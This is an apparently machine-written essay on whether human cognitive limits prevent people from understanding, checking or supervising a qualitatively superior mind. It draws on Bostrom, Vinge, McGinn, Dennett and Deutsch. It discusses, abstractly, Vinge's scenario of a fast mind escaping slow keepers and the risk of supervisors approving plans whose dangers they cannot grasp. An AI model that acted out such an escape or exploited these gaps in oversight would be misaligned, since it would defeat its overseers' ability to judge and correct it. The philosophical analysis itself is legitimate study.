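# Whether human cognitive limits bound our ability to understand or supervise a superior mind

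## What the question asks and the argument behind it

Philosophers and AI safety researchers both study whether people could understand or supervise a mind much more capable than their own. Philosophers have long asked whether human thought has fixed limits that put some truths permanently out of reach. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, ask the more practical question of whether people could still tell if a machine's work was sound, and stop the machine if it was not, once it reasoned better than any person. This worry took its modern form in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

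For decades nobody had a system on which to test this question, but by late 2026 that had partly changed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among recent AI results a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. In November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof, found while working with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Researchers can now study how people cope with work of this kind.

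### Four abilities

Discussions of the subject often run together four abilities that can come apart.

Understanding a mind means knowing why it thinks and acts as it does, well enough to explain this and to predict related cases. A teacher who notices that a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger understands the pupil's mistakes and can tell which problems the pupil will get wrong next. Predicting a mind requires less. A café owner may know that a customer orders tea at eight every morning without knowing why. Checking a mind's work means establishing that a particular output is correct or acceptable. Someone who couldn't cut a key can still test it by turning it in the lock. Controlling a mind means keeping what it does within bounds, whatever it is thinking, as a parent does by setting a spending limit on a teenager's bank card.

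Supervision is a kind of control in which the supervisor judges how a system behaves and corrects it based on that judgement. A spending limit alone is control without supervision, but a parent who reads the monthly statement and then lowers the limit is supervising.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In the essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) used "superintelligence" to mean a general intelligence that far outperforms the best human brains in every cognitive domain that matters. His 2014 book of the same name distinguishes three forms, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans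 cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the things humans already do.

A mind can escape its supervisors through speed alone. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Yet every thought in the escape plan would be an ordinary human thought, and a keeper who found the notes and had enough time to read them could follow each step. Similarly, perhaps no single person could take in everything that a million human-level workers produced, but people could divide the reading among themselves. In both cases the supervisors are able to follow any given piece of the work but lack the time and staff to follow all of it.

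A mind of higher quality is different, because extra time and staff may never be enough to understand or supervise it. Vinge called the fast kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and the higher-quality kind "strong". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even in a thousand years. Bostrom's book draws a similar comparison between people and other animals. If a quality superintelligence stood to people as people stand to dogs, people might not be able to understand its work, just as a dog can't understand algebra.

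The comparison between people and dogs assumes that a similar gap could exist between a superior mind and people. But the gap between people and dogs may come mostly from a threshold that humans crossed once, when they acquired language and general reasoning, and there may be no second threshold of that importance. The comparison also considers only unaided brains, while people do their hardest thinking with notation, instruments and colleagues. Bostrom also compares humans with and without certain cognitive capabilities, which avoids the jump between species. This second comparison makes it plausible that lacking one faculty can put a whole kind of task out of reach, but it cannot show that there are useful faculties which every human lacks.

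We can't set the strong question aside by building only fast machines or only numerous ones. Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could spend its extra time designing a better one.

### The argument

A mind is qualitatively superior if it can do intellectual work that no human can do in practice, not just do human work faster or by running more copies of itself. The argument that people could not supervise such a mind has four premises.

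1. A qualitatively superior mind is possible.
2. Human cognition has fixed limits, and such a mind exceeds them.
3. Understanding such a mind, predicting it or checking its work takes capacities beyond those limits.
4. Supervision needs at least one of these: understanding, prediction or checking.

Therefore, people could not supervise a qualitatively superior mind.

The conclusion follows only if premise 3 holds for all three abilities. If people could check what such a mind produced, they could supervise it that way, even if they could neither understand nor predict it. A critic therefore needs to show only that people would have one of the three abilities. The conclusion also leaves open whether people could control the mind by some means that does not depend on judging its work.

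Each premise has its opponents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute premise 1 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. The physicist David Deutsch rejects premise 2, holding that any mind past a certain threshold can understand whatever can be explained, while believers in "cognitive closure" think that a mind's make-up can permanently bar it from some truths. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two AI safety researchers who have proposed ways for people to judge AI work with AI help, dispute premise 3 as it applies to checking, arguing that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to find. Premise 4 is hard to deny, given what supervision means, and its critics tend to argue that people can do without full supervision. Narayanan and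 Kapoor point to methods from ordinary computer security and engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires and making its actions reversible. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued similarly by the early 1990s that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely, and Vinge's story of the locked house was a reply to him.

### How much room lies above human ability

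Premise 1 depends on how far ability can rise above the human level. One reason to expect ample room is that the brain has constraints that artificial systems need not share. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists several, including cell count, energy supply, signal speed, memory capacity and the reliability of the parts. He thinks it very likely that some systems without these constraints could learn and reason much better than people can. According to Bostrom's book, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and their number isn't limited by the size of a skull.

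But most of these advantages are in speed or number, so they support the first two forms of superintelligence far better than the third, quality. In 2009 Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory, but he conceded that such "qualitative" gains are harder to predict. The case for quality superintelligence has to be less direct.

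The argument that machines could surpass human intelligence usually appeals to coincidence. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), following Bostrom, argues that if machines could reach human-level general intelligence but never pass it, nothing we know of would explain why the limit fell there. Evolution produced the human brain by blind search, under pressure to keep it small and limit its energy use. It would be odd if that process had stopped at the highest level that any mind can reach.

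*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate how far AI is from those limits in "effective compute", the amount of computing available after allowing for better software. For software, it starts by comparing AI with the brain. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the note projected about 10<sup>29</sup> for training a model two generations after GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful, that model would learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves at least five factors of ten to gain. The note adds another four to ten for software that learns more efficiently than the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution left the brain poorly optimised. The middle of the resulting range is about twelve factors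 of ten. Better chips might contribute a further six before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information.

Forethought calls these figures rough. A more basic limitation is that they measure only how much thinking a machine could do, not what kind of mind would do it. A trillionfold gain in effective compute might produce a new kind of mind or a vast number of minds much like ours, and nobody knows the rate at which one converts into the other.

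Intelligence certainly has an upper limit. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), uses a formal measure of intelligence on which an idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but he leaves open where humans stand on that scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. Real machines may also stop well short of the optimum because of their hardware, their algorithms or a lack of suitable training data. None of this places the limit near the human level, but it does mean that a superior mind would still have limits.

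Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), uses the same uncertainty against the optimists. Walsh argues that intelligence is complex, and that complex phenomena sometimes have limits nobody would have guessed from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number, the observation that human social groups hold between about 100 and 250 stable relationships. He grants that there is no reason to think people are close to a limit on intelligence, but sees little reason to think the limit lies far beyond them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but a weaker answer to the argument from coincidence, because Dunbar's number reflects the size of a primate brain, and a limit of that sort would not obviously apply to a machine.

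Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a more specific doubt. They think AI is unlikely to level off around the human level, at least counting what many AI systems can do together. That qualification matters because they also discuss what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mainly from what people have written and may only be able to recombine the concepts they find there, in which case their superiority would consist of speed and memory. The researchers ask what a modern model would achieve if it were trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, and judge it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. That may well be right, but no person arrived at it from reading alone either, so the thought experiment may tell us more about the need for experiments than about a limit on machine thought. The mathematical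 results of 2026 do not settle the matter, since a proof that escaped people for a century could come from new concepts or from a very fast and wide search with old ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest case that humans are already near the useful maximum. They object to charts that place mice, chimpanzees, people and future machines along one line, because intelligence is not well defined across species and cannot be measured on a single scale. They argue that what counts is power over the environment, which people have gained through tools and knowledge while their brains hardly changed. They treat chess, where machines far surpass people, as a special case because it rewards fast calculation. In many other fields, they argue, chance plays so large a part in events that nobody can do much better than trained people already do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform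 trained humans in two such fields, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

In the summer of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus matched ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, against people with exceptional track records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

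We would expect a draw if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but also if AI were passing through the human level on its way up. The programs have improved so quickly that the second explanation is hard to dismiss. If their scores level off over the next few seasons, that will support the idea that humans and AI share a ceiling. If they pull clearly ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed. There is less evidence on persuasion. In the tests Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the most anyone was asked to give up was a £20 bonus, so the results tell us little about whether people can be persuaded to act against their interests.

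Even a firm ceiling in forecasting would not apply to every field. Chance limits what anyone can know about next year's elections, but it sets no such limit in mathematics, where AI advanced furthest in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who have AI assistance, but those people can keep level with machines only if they know when the help is good. If they can judge that, the comparison is fair and much of the worry goes away. Otherwise, the assisted human is more capable only because the machine is, and the objection does not refute premise 1.

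## Whether some truths are closed to the human mind

Premise 2 of the argument is that human cognition has fixed limits and that a qualitatively superior mind would exceed them. Everyone accepts that human memory and thinking speed are limited. In the strongest version of the premise, some truths would also stay out of human reach however much time people had, because human minds cannot form the concepts needed to grasp them. Philosophers call this view mysterianism.

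### What closure means

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989): a type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot, and a person what a monkey cannot. A property is no less real because a mind cannot grasp it, just as ultraviolet light is real although people cannot see it.

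McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if human minds cannot solve it but another kind of mind could, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Only relative closure supports premise 2, because a truth that no mind can reach gives a superior mind no advantage over us.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor had already proposed similar ideas. Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. How living things pass on their traits was a problem, not a mystery, even in the centuries when nobody could answer it. Fodor called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its organisation keeps it from having certain important beliefs.

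In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) set three strict conditions for closure in this sense. The obstacle has to lie in the mind itself, so regions of space too distant to observe do not count. It has to hold in principle, and not just for lack of time, interest or money. And it has to be complete, so that the mind could never produce a true theory of the thing at all. So a proof that took a thousand years to read would not be closed to us, even though nobody would ever finish it.

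### The argument from biology

Mysterians see no reason why the human brain should be able to understand everything, since it is an evolved organ like the stomach, which cannot digest everything. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out Fodor's version of this argument in steps.

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A built-in structure restricts the thoughts that a mind can have.
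3. A mind with such restrictions is closed to some true and important beliefs.
4. Therefore, human minds are closed to some true and important beliefs.

Fodor supports the opening steps by pointing out that things without structure, such as bricks, do not learn or believe anything. Chomsky makes a similar argument from language. In his view, children can learn a language from patchy evidence because they are born expecting languages to have a certain form, and the same expectations would stop them from learning a language of a very different form. He suggests that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories available to them and puts others out of reach. Alien scientists with a different faculty might hold theories that we could never understand.

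The physicist David Wolpert (2022) also argues, in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, that natural selection should have left our ancestors with the least brainpower they could survive on, because brains use far more energy for their weight than most other organs. So if a complete science requires some mental ability that neither helped our ancestors on the savannah nor came as a by-product of one that did, we should expect to lack it.

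This argument has trouble explaining the science we do have, such as particle physics, which did not help our ancestors survive either. Wolpert raises this problem himself, and suggests that culture and technology built on each other and took people far beyond what survival required. If so, we can infer little about the limits of human understanding from the needs of hunter-gatherers. He replies that this process may only have enlarged the abilities people started with, without adding new kinds. That may be true, but it is a further claim, and the large amount of energy that brains use is not evidence for it.

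Vlerick argues that limits on the thoughts a mind can have do not imply that any truths are closed to it. He asks us to imagine two creatures that think about space differently. One locates a point by its coordinates. The other divides space into squares, then divides each square into smaller squares until it has narrowed down the point. Each may be unable to think the way the other does, yet both can pick out the same point with equal precision. So a mind that cannot represent something in one way may still be able to represent it in another.

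This shows that closure does not follow from built-in structure. It does not show that human minds are open to everything, and Vlerick does not say that it does. A third creature, able only to tell left from right, could not pick out most points. To find out which of these creatures we resemble, we would have to look at what people have managed to represent, because we can't infer the answer just from the fact that the mind is a biological organ.

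Vlerick also objects that the argument considers only unaided brains. In *The end of inquiry?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) go further, arguing that with tools and collaboration, human comprehension may have no outer limit.

### McGinn's example

Fodor and Chomsky argue that some truths must be closed to the human mind, but they do not prove that any particular truth is. McGinn tries to identify one. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, then argues that people have no way to grasp that property.

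Introspection shows us our experiences but not how the brain produces them. Studying the brain shows us tissue and activity arranged in space, and McGinn thinks nothing of this sort could make it clear why an experience arises. He argues that scientists form ideas of things they cannot observe by extending what they observe, as when they think of molecules as very small objects, and that extending our observations of the brain would only give us more matter arranged in space. In a 1993 book he argued more generally that people understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the rules for combining them, and that this works for physics and grammar but fails for consciousness, free will and the self.

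On McGinn's account, more intelligence would not help. He writes that descendants with much larger brains would be just as baffled by consciousness if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He suspects that the true theory of consciousness is fairly simple. On his view, we can't grasp it because of the type of problem it is, not its size. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, Fodor wondered whether being "not smart enough" and being "smart in the wrong way" might be the same thing.

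If our limits come from the kind of intelligence we have, a mind could be far more capable than ours in every science and still share our blind spot, while a simpler mind with a different design might not. McGinn's argument therefore supports only half of premise 2, the claim that human cognition has fixed limits. To show that a superior mind would exceed those limits, we would need a separate reason to think it forms concepts differently. A machine that took its concepts from human writing might form them as we do.

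In *Mysteries and Scandals*, Pérez (2005) questions whether McGinn has found a limit at all, and attacks the view of the mind that his 1993 book relies on. McGinn describes the mind as a collection of specialized modules. One supplies our common-sense ideas about physical objects and another our common-sense ideas about minds. He argues that we cannot replace the ideas about minds with the new concepts that a solution would need. Pérez points out that physicists did replace the common-sense ideas about objects. If both sets of ideas come from modules, McGinn has to explain why only the ideas about minds are permanent, and she finds no such explanation in his work.

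Pérez also questions McGinn's claim that a "faculty of reason", with a fixed method of elements and rules, does all theoretical work. The main modular theories of the mind include no such faculty. Fodor thought that general reasoning was not modular, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who explains much of mental life by evolved modules, treats science as an exception. To the claim that scientists extend what they observe, Pérez replies that nobody arrived at the concepts of energy or spin by picturing smaller versions of visible things. This last objection is the most damaging, because it means that physics already has concepts that scientists did not form in the way McGinn describes.

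Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn cannot easily maintain that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that we happen to be unable to reach. He agrees with McGinn that if the world exists independently of our minds, parts of it may be beyond our understanding. But McGinn thinks we cannot find the property that explains consciousness because it is not spatial, and people usually call Descartes' theory of the soul non-natural for the same reason.

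### The comparison with animals

The other main argument for closure builds on the comparison with animals that Vinge and Bostrom used. Boudry (2017), in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, gives the usual version but rejects its conclusion. The argument is that a dog will never understand prime numbers, and human minds also evolved with particular strengths and weaknesses, so there are probably truths that humans will never understand.

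Wolpert argues statistically that humans almost certainly lack some ability needed to understand reality. Every other species that has ever lived was unable to understand some part of our science. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the next will have it with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is very close to 1 when *n* is in the billions. Wolpert admits that the calculation is crude. A more serious problem is that the same formula would make it almost certain that humans can't do long division, since no other species can.

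A more modest version of the comparison is still defensible. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) likens it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways. An argument like this makes an idea worth taking seriously but doesn't establish how likely it is to be true.

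The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), thinks the comparison fails even on these terms. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it cannot understand questions about electrons either. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he writes. But people understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness very well. Dennett says that to make a convincing case, McGinn would need an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could not understand the answer. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and holds that no such creature can exist, because understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers.

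Kriegel's claim is plausible for questions with a fixed set of answers, but much less so for questions that ask how or why. Anyone who understands the question "Is there life on Mars?" knows what "yes" and "no" would mean. But a child can wonder how a telephone carries a voice with no idea what an explanation would look like.

McGinn's own example is an imaginary mind of the kind the philosopher David Hume described, in which every idea is a copy of something it has sensed. Such a mind could notice that gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it warms up, and wonder why. It could never find the answer, because it could not form the idea of molecules. The example shows that a mind could be able to ask a question but permanently unable to answer it, which Dennett doubts, though it is not the real case he asked for.

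*Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (McGinn, 2021) helps explain how this is possible. It distinguishes believing that the tallest man, whoever he is, is over eight feet tall from believing this of a particular man one has met. The first belief needs only a description. Similarly, people can ask about "whatever property of the brain explains consciousness" while knowing nothing about that property except that it fits the description.

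Dennett's second argument starts from people's ability to understand an endless variety of sentences. The best possible explanation of consciousness is somewhere among all the possible short books in English, and he asks why we could not understand that book too. But a reader can follow the grammar of a sentence without understanding what it is about. Someone with no training in mathematics can read a page of a graduate textbook aloud and learn nothing from it. Training would make the textbook understandable, but it is disputed whether training would do the same for every possible book.

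Demircioğlu defends the comparison with animals by separating two kinds of closure. In linguistic closure, a creature cannot grasp something because it cannot understand questions about it, which presumably takes language. In non-linguistic closure, the failure has nothing to do with understanding questions. Dennett's and Kriegel's objection applies only to the linguistic kind. Dennett himself accepted that a chimpanzee can grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal asks questions in words, so some other difference between their minds must be responsible, and people could have limits of that sort despite having language. A later reply, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (Demircioğlu, 2017), rejects a separate argument of Kriegel's against McGinn.

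This seems a good defence of the possibility of closure, which is all Demircioğlu claims. Dennett's remark about the monkey could also apply to us. If some truths stood to us as electrons stand to monkeys, we would not be baffled by them, because we would never think of them. A lack of obvious mysteries in a field is therefore weak evidence that people can understand everything in it.

### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

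Mysterians rely heavily on the fact that some problems leave people bewildered. Vlerick and Boudry argue that bewilderment is evidence that people lack an intuitive grasp of a theory. People can represent part of the world correctly, by having a true theory of it, without grasping that theory intuitively. They can also find a false theory easy to grasp, as they did for centuries with Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth.

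Vlerick and Boudry give the example of quantum mechanics, according to which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how such particles behave. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn has shown at most that a true theory of consciousness would never feel satisfying, not that scientists could not find one. Marzęda (2021) also concludes that mysterianism rests on an equivocation.

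McGinn has since restated his position as a list of short theses in *Mysterianism Revisited*. One is that understanding a theory differs from understanding what the theory is about. Another is that people can get used to mysteries without solving them. He calls Newton's *Principia* "the ultimate text in mysterious Western science". Newton gave a law that predicts how bodies attract each other, but he could not say how one body acts on another across empty space. McGinn could likewise say that quantum mechanics remains a mystery even though physicists have the equations.

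The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that people can have a correct theory and use it while still finding something about its subject puzzling. They differ over whether to call that closure. For supervision, the ability to use the theory matters most. Engineers who can calculate what a device will do can predict its behaviour and test whether it meets its requirements, even if the physics behind it never feels natural to them. Losing this intuitive understanding would not, by itself, stop people from predicting or checking.

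### What people cannot even imagine

In their reply, Vlerick and Boudry assume that people could at least write down the true theory. Wolpert questions this in his essay. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand any question about physics or even have the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require other ideas, as basic as that of a question, that we can never have. He is not concerned with facts that are merely out of reach, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur, because people understand what it would mean to know that number.

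Wolpert's main evidence is the form of human mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite list of such statements. Human language has the same form. Wolpert thinks it would be remarkable luck if a system that evolved for talking round the campfire could express everything about the universe. An ant that described the world in scent trails might think its system complete, because it could not conceive of anything the system left out. Wolpert suspects that mathematics seems to fit the world so well only because we notice the parts it fits. He suggests that we may be missing, for example, proofs that are infinitely long, or that extend in several dimensions instead of running in a line.

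Mathematicians already study infinitely long statements, but Wolpert argues that they describe these statements in finite ones, and so refer to them without grasping them. He also concedes that his own essay is a finite string of symbols and may be incomplete for the reasons he gives.

Whatever this shows about reality, it does little to separate people from machines. Digital computers also work on finite strings of symbols from a finite set, so if that form limits what we can understand, it also limits an AI system running on ordinary hardware. Wolpert mentions "super-Turing" computers, which could do what no ordinary computer can, as a possible way around the limit, but nobody has built one.

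The same difficulty affects Wolpert's argument from mathematical logic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding such a statement as a new axiom makes a stronger system, but that system will have gaps of its own, and so on without end. Wolpert infers that however far we extend our minds, there could be more powerful ones above us. The theorem does allow for this endless series of systems, but it gives no reason to think that any actual machine would stand higher in the series than its builders, who can add axioms too.

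Wolpert thinks that successors to humanity, whether biological or artificial, will probably be able to conceive of more than we can, and he proposes asking them whether there are things we cannot imagine. People could understand the answer "yes", but they would have to take it on trust because they could not grasp any example.

### What closure would mean for judging another mind

If McGinn is right that the nature of consciousness is closed to us, people will never know why brains give rise to experience, and they may never be able to tell whether a machine has experiences. That would matter for how we ought to treat the machine, but we might still be able to judge its plans. Nobody knows how an engineer's brain produces experience, yet other engineers can tell whether her bridge will stand, because that depends on loads and materials.

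Closure threatens supervision when the closed truth is relevant to what the supervisor must judge. McGinn's Humean mind, for example, can think only of what it has sensed, so it could not form the idea of radiation. If asked to approve a store for radioactive waste, it could still keep animals nearby and reject the plan if they fell ill. But if the illness took thirty years to appear, the test would reveal the danger too late, and the supervisor would have no theory with which to predict it.

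A supervisor puzzled by the plan would at least have a reason to hold it back, but one in the position of Dennett's monkey would notice nothing missing and might approve it with complete confidence. The arguments for closure don't show how often people would be in that position. Fodor and Chomsky do not say where the limits lie, and McGinn's examples, such as free will and the self, come from philosophy. None of them gives a particular reason to expect closed truths in software, engineering or medicine, where people would most often need to judge a superior mind's work.

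## Whether humans can in principle understand anything, and what memory and speed allow

David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, rejects premise 2 most directly. He accepts that human brains are slow and forgetful but denies that any idea is permanently beyond them. In his view, a superior mind's only advantages over people would be speed and memory. His argument starts from a result about computers.

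### What any computer can do

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works like a clerk with pencil and paper. It looks at one symbol at a time, and a short table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves along the paper and which rule it uses next. Turing showed that one machine of this kind can imitate any other if someone writes the other machine's rules on its paper. Mathematicians call such a machine universal. Nielsen's *Interesting problems* notes that Turing and his supervisor Alonzo Church did this work before modern computers existed, and that it helped engineers build the first ones.

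Anyone who can copy symbols and look things up in a table could, with enough paper and time, carry out any computation that a computer can, including the one that runs an AI system. Deutsch regards this as a fact about physics as well as mathematics. He told the investor Naval Ravikant that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but that unless quantum theory is wrong, those computers could not compute anything that ours can't.

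### From computing to explaining

Deutsch then goes a step further and calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him why no AI could be fundamentally more intelligent than a person. His answer comes to this:

1. Whatever a mind does is a computation, and a universal computer can carry out any computation.
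2. The human brain is a universal computer, limited only in speed and memory.
3. People can add speed and memory to their brains.
4. Human thought, the "software" that runs on the brain, can reach any explanation that such a computer could hold.

Therefore, people can come to understand anything that a superior mind understands.

The first three steps are about hardware. Only the fourth is about explaining, and it does not follow from the others, because carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Suppose a language model uses 10<sup>12</sup> arithmetic operations to produce each word. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 32,000 years to work out a single word. At the end she would know which word came next but not why, and she might not even know the language. Being able to finish the arithmetic in an afternoon would not help her understand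 it.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, although he knows no Chinese. Some philosophers reply that the man, the book and the paper he writes on together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man can't use that understanding to judge whether an answer is good. A supervisor who worked through a model's calculations by hand would be in the same position.

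Deutsch distinguishes following rules from understanding. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that the main thing a universal machine lacks is knowledge. Someone could program it to speak any language, but it does not come with one. So he needs a separate reason to think that human software can reach every explanation.

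Deutsch gives one of his reasons in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggests that extraterrestrials might have brains adapted to concepts that we can't grasp, much as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch argues that any specialised part of a brain only sends signals and alters the levels of certain chemicals. If someone were born without the part that produces mathematical insight, an artificial device could do its job by computing the same signals.

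This reply shows that a person could gain a missing faculty if somebody knows which signals the device should send. Engineers could learn this by studying the brains of people who have the faculty, but if every human lacks it, the only working example would be the superior mind. People would then have to copy part of that mind into their own heads, or let it design the implant, before they could judge whether doing so was wise.

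In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also argues that a realm only superhuman minds could explain would be no better than the supernatural. But a thing isn't supernatural just because one kind of mind can't explain it. Dogs can't read a railway timetable, for example, but people can. McGinn's notion of relative closure depends on this distinction between what humans can't explain and what no mind can explain.

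When Patel asked Deutsch what could prove him wrong, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because his view is a philosophical theory. He argues instead that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why it is. Mathematicians have done this in some cases, by proving that no procedure can settle every mathematical question. Deutsch thinks that even such a proof would not stop us from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but would still understand the law.

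The demand is reasonable, but it applies to Deutsch too. Turing proved that some machines can carry out every computation that any machine of their kind can, but nobody has proved anything similar about explanations, or even defined "explanation" precisely enough to try.

### What apes, cats and other people suggest

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, though the transfer would take intricate changes to its neurons. This weakens the argument from hardware. If he is right, a creature can have suitable hardware and still be unable to understand something with the mind it has, since no ape will ever learn quantum theory by studying it. The same could be true of us, unless human software has crossed a final threshold beyond which a mind can understand any explanation.

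Deutsch thinks it has, and he thinks a mind has either an unlimited ability to explain or none. Patel offered a counterexample. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump at the handle. It seems to have formed a theory and tested it, which would be a limited kind of creativity. If limited kinds exist, ours may be a larger one. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that also works in new surroundings, just as a wolf can dodge trees it has never seen. That may be right about the cat, but it doesn't rule out a limited ability to explain, and Deutsch gives no independent reason to think one is impossible.

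Patel also said that in a national survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether these people could really learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, leaving aside people with serious brain damage. He compared them to a friend who will never speak Mandarin because he will never want to badly enough, and to his own relatives, who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

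Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that differences in IQ lie in the hardware. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as parents responding to some feature of a child's appearance, which twins would share wherever they grew up. This is possible, but the genetic explanation is simpler, because Deutsch's requires a cause that adoptive parents in different homes reliably respond to and that researchers have missed.

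Accepting it would not refute universality, though. Pinker explained in the discussion with Walker that heritability measures how much of the variation within a group of people is due to genetic differences. It does not show how any one person came to think something, or what that person could learn with more time. People could differ in how fast they learn and still be able to understand the same things, just as a slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one.

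*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue against Deutsch. Two computers can both be universal in theory and still differ enormously in what they get done, because real machines have finite memory and speed. A person who would need two hundred years of study to follow an argument can't follow it in practice, even if she could in principle. A supervisor with a week to approve a plan has a much tighter time limit.

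### Whether finite memory breaks the argument

A universal machine needs unlimited memory. Every real brain and computer is finite, so some programs will always be too large for it. Deutsch accepts this. He told Walker that his own computer was only a very good approximation to a universal one, but that the difference did not matter because their conversation came nowhere near its limits. He also accepts that some tasks take too long, such as versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) that he says nobody could solve within the age of the universe.

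Finite memory alone therefore does not defeat Deutsch's argument, but it means we need to know how large the important explanations are and how much memory people have for them. A person can probably learn a superior mind's reasons for a decision if they fit on ten pages, but no one will learn them if they fill ten million pages and cannot be shortened.

Deutsch argues that people can add whatever memory or speed they lack. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Paper has extended human memory for thousands of years, but it only stores things. To see why a conclusion follows, a reader has to consider the relevant points together. Psychologists have found that people can consider only a small number of points at once, and a library does not increase that number.

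### How much people can hold in mind

Working memory is the store people use to keep things in mind while they think. The psychologist George Miller suggested in the 1950s that it holds about seven items, such as the digits of a local telephone number. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. The estimates differ mainly because people can hold more digits by silently repeating and grouping them. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, Cowan's figure, four plus or minus one, applies when researchers reduce the help people get from grouping and from long-term memory.

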